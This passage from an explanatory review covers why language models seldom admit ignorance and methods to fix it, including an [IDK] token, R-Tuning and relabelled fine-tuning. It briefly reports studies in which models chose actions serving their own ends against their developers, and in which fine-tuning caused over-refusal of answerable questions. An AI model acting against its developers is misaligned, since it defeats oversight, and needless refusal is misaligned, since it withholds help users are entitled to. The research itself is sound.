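### Whether the fault lies in the method or the text

Chen and colleagues conclude that next-word training doesn't produce admissions of ignorance at the right moments. They also conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion. If the second is true, a model trained the same way on a corpus in which people regularly admitted ignorance after hard questions should do the same. None of the eight models had such a corpus, so the experiment can't rule this out.

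The results fit the selection account quite well. It predicts that a model will copy the admissions of ignorance in its training text, including any made only out of courtesy, but will be poor at distinguishing when a real one is due. The results don't support the claim that these models never admit ignorance. All but one produced phrases of uncertainty, but they did not tend to produce them in the right places.

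The models' small size is another reason for caution. The largest of the eight has 1.56 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues accept that models above seven billion might behave differently. They think this unlikely because they saw no sign of improvement as the models grew. But their own Japanese results varied with size. Invented history was harder to predict than real history for the rinna model with 1.3 billion parameters, but not for the two smaller ones. Someone who had tested only those two might have concluded that Japanese models can't distinguish invented history from real history.

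The two tests also measure different things. A high perplexity for the sentence about the Arab Empire means that the model assigned a low probability to text somebody else wrote, whereas an admission of ignorance depends on whether the model can produce an answer. The question "When was Li's grandmother born?" might have a low perplexity for a model that cannot give the date.

### Chat programs that said it too often

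About ten years ago, programmers had the opposite problem, which was that their conversation programs said "I don't know" too often. For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a program on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles, so that it would learn to reply to one line with the next. Its top-ranked reply to each of the questions "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know."

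Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contained those words. Li and colleagues consider that a high rate for such varied text, but it doesn't by itself explain why the phrase ranked first for every question. As with the programs that Roy and colleagues trained on Amazon answers, the stock phrase ranked first because more interesting replies differ from each other, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which covers the same work.

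Suppose 2% of film characters reply to "How old are you?" with "I don't know", and the other 98% are spread evenly over 70 ages, so each age has a probability of 1.4%. A program that picks replies at random according to these probabilities will say "I don't know" one time in fifty. A program that always picks the most likely reply will say it every time, and the film program searched for the most likely reply. Programs with the same text and training can therefore say "I don't know" constantly or almost never, depending on how they choose their output.

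To fix the problem, Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the question. If $S$ is the line that came before and $T$ a possible reply, the program picks the $T$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Take $\lambda = 1$ for simplicity, and suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of all lines and "Twenty-five" makes up 0.01%. As a reply to the question about age, "I don't know" is only twice as likely as usual (2% against 1%), while "Twenty-five" is 140 times as likely as usual, so it wins. In practice the full penalty led to ungrammatical replies, and one version of the method penalised only the first few words. On conversations from Twitter, the best version raised the number of different word pairs per word of output from 0.107 to 0.270.

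Li and colleagues applied the penalty only when the program was choosing a reply, not during training. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a review of the problem, makes the slightly weaker claim that the preference for likely replies may be the cause.

These programs learned to say "I don't know" from dialogue alone, so a model can learn the words from text. Film characters often have to respond to a question, as people do in the recordings that Stivers and Robinson studied, and no moderator deletes their lines, as can happen on a forum. A program that has learned the words may still not use them at the right time. Li and colleagues describe the replies as generic and say they came up regardless of the input.

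Even so, a program that picks the most likely whole reply can abstain when the model has not learned a fact and answer when it has. Suppose 3% of replies to requests for a birthday are "I don't know". If the date never appeared in the training data, the model divides the remaining 97% among 365 dates, which gives each about 0.27%. "I don't know" is then about 11 times as likely as any single date, so the program abstains. When the model has learned the date, as with Einstein's birthday, nearly all of the 97% goes to that date and the program answers. So a corpus with very few admissions of ignorance might be enough for sensible behaviour on this sort of question.

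Language models, however, produce text one word at a time. If replies begin with the month, each month has a probability of about 8%, compared with 3% for an admission of ignorance, so a program that picks the most likely word at each step will start writing a date. Real admissions are also worded in many ways, and each wording has only part of the 3%. Picking the most likely whole reply favours "I don't know" whenever there are many possible answers, even when any of them would be acceptable, as the film program showed.

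### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a much larger base model. In July of that year the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which he asked it ordinary questions and some silly ones. GPT-3 answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Lacker noted that its wrong answers about presidents were good guesses in a way, because each person named had been in charge of something connected with the future country.

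Lacker had started every session with a prompt that OpenAI recommended, made up of five factual questions with correct answers. Nothing in it suggested that a question might not have an answer. GPT-3 continues documents, and this one resembled a quiz with an answer key, which is not a kind of document that contains replies like "that's a silly question". He warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

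Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, wrote a prompt that described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". After he added two examples of nonsense questions, GPT-3 began to reject such questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a follow-up by another blogger, tested a longer version of this prompt. With it, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

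GPT-3 judged questions partly by their wording. It first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "How" was nonsense. The blogger added two sensible "How" questions and the error went away. GPT-3 also rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", which resembles the nonsense example "How do you sporkle a morgle?" Even its correct decisions could be fairly close. In a test of the question about bonks with Cammarata's own prompt, the first word of the rejection had a probability of 36%, and the most likely start of an answer had 17.5%.

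The same blogger had shown in *GPT-3* (2020) that changing the label affects fiction too. With the same title and invented author, GPT-3 wrote more polished openings for a story labeled "an award winning short story" than for one labeled as coming from a fan-fiction site. The fan-fiction openings also had more spelling mistakes. GPT-3 was evidently capable of the better prose in both cases. Likewise, Lacker's results show what GPT-3 did by default after a string of answered questions, but not what it could do with another prompt.

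However, recognising nonsense is easier than recognising one's own ignorance. Anyone can see that a question about bonks makes no sense. Most of GPT-3's errors on sensible questions were on ones it had no way of answering, such as "What have I got in my pocket?" It rejected about half of these as nonsense and made up answers to the rest.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) separated the two by letting GPT-3 answer a question, say "I don't know" to a meaningful question it couldn't answer, or say "yo be real" to nonsense. It said "I don't know" when he asked who Queen Elizabeth's great-great-grandmother's eldest daughter had married, which was reasonable, but it gave the same response when he asked whether Homer quotes the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Of the few questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged it better than chance but not reliable.

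He also put some of the questions to GPT-3 without offering "I don't know", and it gave wrong answers where it had abstained before. This small, informal test suggests that GPT-3 had mostly abstained on the right questions, but that it would use the phrase only when offered it. Similarly, a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* noticed that when only "yo be real" was available, GPT-3 used it on meaningful questions about obscure facts, such as the size of the house in which the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. By 2022, though, OpenAI was offering versions of GPT-3 with some post-training, so these later tests may not show how a pure base model behaves.

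### Confidence that stays in the probabilities

If base models can sort questions even roughly, they must have some information about what they know. The clearest evidence comes from calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format.

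OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers also closely matched how often they were right, on a selection of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The post-trained version that the public used was significantly worse calibrated on those questions than the base model, which had learned only from text.

Multiple-choice questions are a special case because the whole answer is one letter. A model might answer an open question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of each wording is a poor measure of how sure the model is of the city. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead measures confidence by asking each question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.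 The paper then checks whether these confidences match how often the most common answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than one that had also been trained to favour preferred replies over rejected ones.

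Their explanation starts from the next-word loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could therefore reduce its loss by becoming less confident. Training should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can tell which questions belong to the group. The model doesn't need to know which answer is correct to do this, but it has to predict, before it writes the first word, how its own answers would be distributed.

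This theory correctly predicts where calibration fails. When a base model works through a mathematics problem step by step, it usually can't predict its final answer in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was poor in this case. The models were underconfident, because the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right even when it had only a modest lead. They also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated.

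Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help identify which answers are wrong. A model that was 30% confident in every answer, and right 30% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But if a calibrated base model is asked 50 times for an obscure person's birthday, its replies should be scattered over dozens of dates, while 50 replies about Einstein's should mostly agree. Someone who reads only one reply to each question can't see this difference.

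Kadavath and colleagues also tried to get this information more directly. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They then trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. That estimate rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as it should. The models' ability to make these estimates carried over in part to new kinds of task, but they struggled to keep the estimates calibrated on those tasks.

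## Changing the text used for pretraining

Base models carry some information about what they know, but it doesn't determine when they say "I don't know". Since a base model copies the habits of its corpus, an obvious remedy is to change the corpus. Developers could keep more of the non-answers people post, give them more weight in training, label each text with its source, or write new examples of people admitting ignorance. Any of these might make a model abstain more often, but it is much harder to make it abstain on the questions it can't answer itself, rather than those the writers of its training text couldn't answer.

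### Keeping and weighting what people wrote

Dataset builders often drop forum threads that nobody answered. They could keep them, because these threads contain information about how hard a question is. Suppose again that a thousand people read a question and that each reader who knows the answer has a one-in-five chance of posting it. If 50 readers know the answer, the chance that nobody posts it is about 1 in 70,000. If only one reader knows, the chance is 80%.

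A model trained on the raw text of pages with unanswered questions would learn that a page sometimes ends after the question, and a chatbot that copied this would return a blank reply. To prevent this, someone would have to add a line such as "nobody answered this question", which would mislead the model if people didn't answer only because the question was too vague. A reply like "No idea, mine does it too" needs no such editing, but few of these replies survive.

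Keeping unanswered questions and admissions of ignorance in the pretraining data would correct the impression that nearly every question on the web gets an answer. But this text would still reflect what readers didn't know, which may differ from what the model doesn't know. For example, a model may have learned the answer to a gardening question from a botany textbook, even if a thousand gardeners couldn't answer it.

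Developers could also leave the corpus unchanged and give each admission of ignorance in it more weight in the loss, 200 times as much in the fig example. This would compensate for how few admissions there are but not for where they appear, because a single weight amplifies them wherever people already post them. Where they appear also matters, according to Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

Apparently no one has published a test of either proposal on a general language model. Roy and colleagues did roughly the opposite with their Amazon programs when they removed every question that had an "I don't know" reply.

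### Labelling text by source

A model can learn different habits for different sources if each training document starts with a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes, such as the source's domain, in front of its training documents. Users could steer the output by starting their prompt with one of these codes.

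More recent experiments have mostly tested whether labels speed up training. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with either each page's web address or a fine-grained quality score did as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without labels did after 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

Labels would probably let one model hedge at different rates on request, such as those of the web-trained and Wikipedia-trained models in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. But neither of those models hedged clearly more often on unfamiliar questions, so labels would change the model's overall rate of hedging without making it hedge more when a question is unfamiliar.

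Labelling by reliability could even backfire, because some of the most reliable text contains the fewest admissions of ignorance. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) took its quality labels from FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier favours pages that resemble textbooks. A model prompted with the top score would presumably write like a textbook, and textbooks rarely contain such admissions.

### Writing new examples

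Developers have already added generated refusals to pretraining text, though these were refusals of harmful requests rather than admissions of ignorance. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset for which a team turned harmful pages from FineWeb into conversations that model how to refuse. To make the conversations more varied, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher". *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses this kind of data and varies when it appears in training.

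Admissions of ignorance are harder to generate than refusals, because they have to match what the model doesn't know, and whoever writes them before pretraining can't be sure what it will learn. "When was Li's grandmother born?" is unanswerable only for a model that hasn't learned the date, whereas "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" is a suspicious request whichever model receives it.

The best evidence that added text can change a model's behavior comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added generated documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up roughly 1% of the total. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers'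 wishes.

The model with the added documents picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On scenarios the added documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out existing text about AI lowered the 45% rate only to 31%. Much of the difference survived post-training, and adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

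By analogy, pretraining on documents in which AI assistants admit ignorance might make a model abstain more often. The analogy is weaker for whether the model would abstain at the right times, because the models in this experiment could read both actions in the prompt, whereas a model that abstains well has to use information about its own knowledge.

A direct test would add documents that admit ignorance to the pretraining data of one of two otherwise identical models, then count how often each model abstains on questions it can answer and on questions it can't. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, which a large developer could easily afford. No such test seems to have been published, so adding the missing admissions, the most direct correction, is still largely untested at scale.

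### A token for the model's own mistakes

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know: Explicit Modeling of Uncertainty with an [IDK] Token*, avoided having to guess what a model will know. They added a new token, [IDK], to the vocabulary of pretrained models and continued training on ordinary text with a different loss. The token doesn't occur in human-written text, and its meaning comes entirely from the places where the model predicts the next token wrongly.

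Ordinary training compares the model's probabilities, $\hat{y}$, with a target $y$ that puts 100% on the token that actually came next. The new loss moves part of the target to [IDK]:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\hat{y},\ (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{[IDK]}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{[IDK]}}$ is a target with everything on the new token. The share that moves is

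$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next and $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability it gave to any token. $\Pi$ caps the share, and the researchers set it to ½.

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" 40% and "France" 10%. Then $\lambda = \tfrac12(1-\tfrac{10}{40}) = 0.375$, so the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% [IDK]. If "France" had been the model's top choice, $\lambda$ would be zero, and training would use the ordinary loss plus a penalty, $-\ln(1-p_{\text{[IDK]}})$, for any probability on [IDK].

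The cap means that [IDK] never gets more than half of the target probability in a single example. It can still become the top prediction for facts such as birthdays, because the correct date differs from person to person while [IDK] is the same each time. "I don't know" came first among the film program's replies for a similar reason. Unlike that reply, [IDK] gains probability only where the model's best guess was wrong, and loses it where the guess was right.

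The main experiment used Mistral-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, and a billion tokens from The Pile. The researchers then had the model complete factual sentences and counted an [IDK] as an abstention. They report precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. The table converts these figures into counts per 1,000 questions.

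| Test | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 481 | 519 | 406 | 165 | 429 |
| LAMA T-REx | 712 | 288 | 655 | 85 | 260 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 458 | 542 | 443 | 172 | 385 |
| TriviaQA | 520 | 480 | 520 | 197 | 283 |
| PopQA | 355 | 645 | 205 | 57 | 738 |

Averaged over the five tests, precision rose from about 51% to 76%, and recall fell from 51% to 45%. The paper calls the loss of knowledge small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA, where the model stopped giving 150 of its 355 correct answers. It also stopped giving nearly 600 wrong answers, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is.

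More training on the same text with the ordinary loss made little difference on average, so the improvement didn't come from new facts.

However, much of this benefit was available without retraining. The researchers generated several answers from the original model and accepted one only if more than half agreed in meaning. On TriviaQA, this gave 68.5% precision and 52.5% recall, compared with 72.5% and 52.0% for the retrained model. The information was already in the base model's probabilities, as the work on calibration would suggest, and [IDK] makes it visible in a single reply.

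The method also has trouble distinguishing ignorance from a choice between acceptable words. After "She put the book on the", a model that predicts "table" when the text says "shelf" hasn't got a fact wrong, but the loss counts it as a mistake. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. When they had the model write summaries, they ignored the new token because it was likely to appear at some point in a longer text.

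Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. Giving people's admissions of ignorance a very large weight might cause the same problem. Even with both safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

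The retrained Mistral model sometimes abstained in ordinary words too. In a sample of 200 outputs that lacked the right answer, 16% contained a reply such as "unknown" or "mystery". Another 9% were wrong answers to questions that the original model had got right.

### Later work on the token, and a corpus without names

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), Cohen, Fahn and de Melo trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal numbers of several models, whether a model's next answer would be right. The classifiers did better than chance on most of 16 sets of questions, even for base models. They conclude that [IDK] training strengthens this signal of correctness, especially in the early layers. At the best layer, however, average accuracy was slightly lower for the retrained Mistral model (0.67) than for the original (0.69).

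*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses a similar token in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and places it after the answer. This worked better than placing it first, which makes the model commit itself before it has produced an answer to judge.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed facts from the pretraining text rather than adding admissions of ignorance. They replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184, but left dates and numbers unchanged. They then trained pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the original text and the other on the altered text. In the pair trained on 20 billion tokens, the original-text model answered 33.8% of LAMA questions correctly without any supporting text, and the altered-text model answered 3.7%.

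The models without names did better when they could consult documents. With passages from Wikipedia, the score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 35.7 to 44.9, and abstentions rose from 11% to 19%. Calibration also improved. The models in this comparison had 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all their models for each test, so the abstentions don't come from pretraining alone.

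This approach is useful for a system that always looks things up, but it doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance when it has nothing to consult. A sentence such as "PERSON184 was born on 3 July" still shows the model that a date follows "was born on". The results without supporting text measure how often the models were right, not whether they abstained or guessed.

### Reactions to a late bus

If a corpus contained more people voicing their limitations, a model might learn when to abstain, or it might only learn to sound unsure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment, though with fine-tuning rather than pretraining, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, from each of six beliefs about oneself, including being incapable and being capable.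 They then trained small add-ons for existing chat models, one per belief, on about 340 reactions each. The training sets used the same situations and questions and differed only in the reactions.

The training text contained no factual questions like those in the test, and it rarely included the words "I don't know", which appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions.

The researchers then gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions got about equally many right. With it, the "incapable" version of Llama-3.1-8B gave "I don't know" an average probability of 9.8% on questions that both versions had answered correctly, compared with 3.1% for the "capable" version. Across the five pairs of versions, the "incapable" version's average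 was 2.7 to 5.6 times the "capable" version's.

A model that had learned when to abstain should show a larger increase on questions it gets wrong. The table compares the increase on all questions with the increase on questions that both versions answered correctly. Each increase is the difference between the reported probabilities.

| Model | Increase on all questions | Increase on questions both answered correctly |
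|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (three runs) | 6.8 to 8.7 points | 6.7 to 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 points | 11.1 points |

The two columns are nearly the same. The training made the model more likely to say "I don't know" whether or not it had the answer, so it caused over-refusal and did not improve the model's judgement.

Reactions written from the belief of being worthless contained "I don't know" slightly more often (5 times in 343), yet they raised the option's probability less in every set of models. Text that expressed incompetence without using that phrase seems to have made the models generally reluctant to answer.

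These comparisons are between opposite beliefs, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the "incapable" training and how much from the "capable" training. The researchers also measured the probability of an option on a list, not what the models write when they aren't given the phrase.

Most admissions of ignorance in a corpus are somebody else's words, which might weaken the effect. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, the trained belief still spread to other answers on a psychological questionnaire in Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters as strongly as in the original version. They didn't report how this change affected "I don't know" answers.

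If pretraining works similarly, the way people phrase their ignorance matters. "No idea, I'm useless with plants" is about the writer's own ability, while a historian's "We don't know. Seriously." is about the evidence. A developer who added millions of self-deprecating replies to the training text could produce a model that declines to answer questions it can answer.

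## Fine-tuning on what the model itself gets wrong

Nobody can be sure before pretraining which people's birthdays a model will learn, but developers can test it afterwards. They can then fine-tune it to answer "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong, so that its admissions of ignorance match the gaps in its own knowledge rather than a forum reader's.

Fine-tuning examples normally give the right answer whether or not the model could already produce it. Schulman predicted in 2023 that this practice would teach a model to make things up, and two teams tested the prediction in 2024.

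### Teaching a model facts it lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what their model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" For each question they collected 170 answers, varying the example questions that came before it. If all 170 were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. Benedict is in Hubbard County, but the model's guesses included Louisiana and Texas. About 36% of the facts in their data were unknown.

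They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers and varied the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other people and places, so a copy could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test scores were usually best after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when a copy had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the copies could reproduce every training answer, and many had become worse at the test.

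| Fine-tuning examples | Test accuracy at the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The copy trained only on unknown facts even began to miss questions that the original model had answered reliably. On questions the original got right with every set of examples, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its best point in training to 55.8% at the end.

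A straight-line formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the copy has learned so far, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, though by less. For example, a copy that had learned where unfamiliar places are became worse at saying who founded a company.

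This result differs somewhat from Schulman's prediction. A copy trained only on answers gives an answer to every question, so the test couldn't show whether it had become more willing to guess. The copy did give more wrong answers to questions the model could once answer, and Gekhman and colleagues note that it may have forgotten those facts or may still have them without producing them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later finding that the words of newly learned answers also become more likely in irrelevant contexts. This would cause errors even in a model with no habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model.

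Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly. When a training question is about something the model has never come across, nothing it has learned helps it predict the answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a blind guess, the same for every unfamiliar question:

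$$P_{\text{blind}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\arg\min$ picks the set of probabilities $P$ with the lowest total loss. With the ordinary next-word loss, this $P$ is the mix of answers to the unfamiliar questions in the training set.

To check this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. On test questions the model knew little about, its predictions drifted towards half B and half C. The predictions of a copy trained on evenly spread answers drifted towards an even spread.

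They then used trivia questions to test "I don't know" as a training answer:

- One copy learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another learned "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the questions became less familiar.
- A control copy learned just as many examples of "I don't know", but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

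The control is the most useful part, because the number of admissions was the same and only their placement changed. This experimental result parallels the conclusion from Kalai and colleagues' theorem that abstentions have to be in the right place, and it suggests that fine-tuning can put them there.

### The procedure, on three questions

The remedy that follows from these results takes five steps:

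1. Collect questions with known answers, of the kind that people will ask.
2. Have the model answer each one, preferably several times.
3. Compare its answers with the truth.
4. Keep the correct answer as the training answer where the model succeeded, and write "I don't know" where it failed.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result and test it on new questions.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of this method. The paper includes these three questions as test cases, with answers from a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Suppose they were training questions and the model had given the same answers.

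| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta | Jakarta | Jakarta |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | Miami | New York | I don't know |
| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Physics | Music | I don't know |

The correct answers serve only to grade the model's answers. The fine-tuning data then omits them for two of the three questions, so the model never learns to answer "Miami" when it lacks the fact.

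The wording of the training answer matters. Zhang and colleagues used 16 stock phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", most of which describe the state of human knowledge. Their fine-tuned model replied that Willenborg's birthplace "is not known" and that it is impossible to know where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris. The model was right not to guess, but it replaced one falsehood with another by saying that nobody knows when it should have said that it didn't know.

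Gekhman and colleagues tried the relabelling on their mixture of known and unknown facts. Without it, the model answered every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. After relabelling, it answered about 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. Relabelling therefore prevented about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 7 correct ones. Further training no longer lowered the accuracy of the model's answers, so relabelling also seems to have prevented much of the damage from unknown facts.

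### How R-Tuning did

Zhang and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained models on some categories of short factual questions and some exam subjects, then tested them on new questions from the same categories and from others. The table shows their figures for LLaMA-13B, the largest model they tested, converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

| Test | Right, ordinary fine-tuning | Wrong, ordinary fine-tuning | Right, relabelled | Wrong, relabelled | Abstained, relabelled |
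|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, same categories | 665 | 335 | 383 | 57 | 560 |
| Facts, new categories | 418 | 582 | 230 | 72 | 698 |
| Exams, same subjects | 430 | 570 | 244 | 181 | 575 |
| Exams, new subjects | 512 | 488 | 325 | 158 | 517 |

Relabelling removed most of the wrong answers in every test, but it also removed many right ones. On facts from the same categories, it removed 282 right answers and 278 wrong ones, so it was worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. On facts from new categories, it removed nearly three wrong answers for each right one.

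The procedure needs a reliable way to tell whether a model knows an answer or guessed it. Zhang and colleagues asked each question only once, and on a four-option exam a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Their smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, scored about 21% on the exam questions before any fine-tuning, so most of the questions it supposedly knew must have been lucky guesses. After fine-tuning on the relabelled data, it answered only 6% of the questions in the familiar subjects and was right on 22% of those, which is no better than chance.

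Asking each question repeatedly reduces the problem. In another version, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This version generally ranked answers better by reliability, and it can sort questions without the correct answers. However, it labels half the questions as uncertain no matter how much the model knows, and it treats consistent errors as knowledge.

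The main version of Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Users then get an answer with a warning, which is often more helpful than no answer. But this version also trains the model on facts it hasn't learned, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. The harm was probably small here, because Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, while in Gekhman and colleagues' later experiment the harm appeared after many passes.

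Developers can also avoid the damage by leaving out facts the model hasn't learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account when it fine-tuned its Llama 3 models, making sure the examples matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

### Inventing the gaps

A model fine-tuned on relabelled examples might take a shortcut and learn only which topics are hard. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 53% of the questions about where somebody was born were unknown to the model, compared with 5% of those about which country something is in. A model that abstained on every birthplace question and answered every country question would therefore appear to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

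*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to rule this out, called Prereq-Tune. The method uses two kinds of small add-on to a model. A knowledge add-on contains facts about invented people, and a skill add-on learns how to respond while a knowledge add-on is in place. After training, the researchers remove the knowledge add-on, and the skill should carry over to the facts the model learned in pretraining.

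For abstention, they train knowledge add-ons that contain different facts. The skill add-on learns to answer a question when the fact is present and to say "I don't know" to the same question when it is missing. Since the wording is identical, the skill add-on has to rely on what the model has stored. The facts are about invented people, so the model can't have read about them before, and nobody has to work out which facts it had already learned.

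A separate test suggests that answers follow the stored facts. One knowledge add-on described an invented person, Mira Telka, as an astrophysicist, and another described her as an architect. Across a set of such conflicting facts, the model's answer matched the add-on in use about 95% of the time.

The careful design removed a possible shortcut but improved abstention only slightly. Liu and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning on questions about real people and things whose answers Llama-3-8B knew. Mistaken abstentions fell from 35.5% with R-Tuning to 33.6% with their method, and correct answers rose from 53.2% to 54.9%. On questions the model didn't know, abstentions barely changed, from 85.3% to 85.6%. The whole test had 2,152 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

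The same paper contains some of the best evidence that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model less accurate. After Liu and colleagues trained the model on invented biographies without first supplying the facts, 15% of its claims about real people were correct, compared with 33% after ordinary training on real biographies. When they supplied the facts first, training on similar invented biographies raised accuracy to 45%.

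### Rewarding agreement between two answers

The 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains a model without fixed labels. The model answers a trivia question and, separately, a question about whether it knows the answer. It earns a reward for "Yes" when its trivia answer is right and for "No" when that answer is wrong. Correct trivia answers earn an additional reward, so that the model can't score well by getting everything wrong and admitting it.

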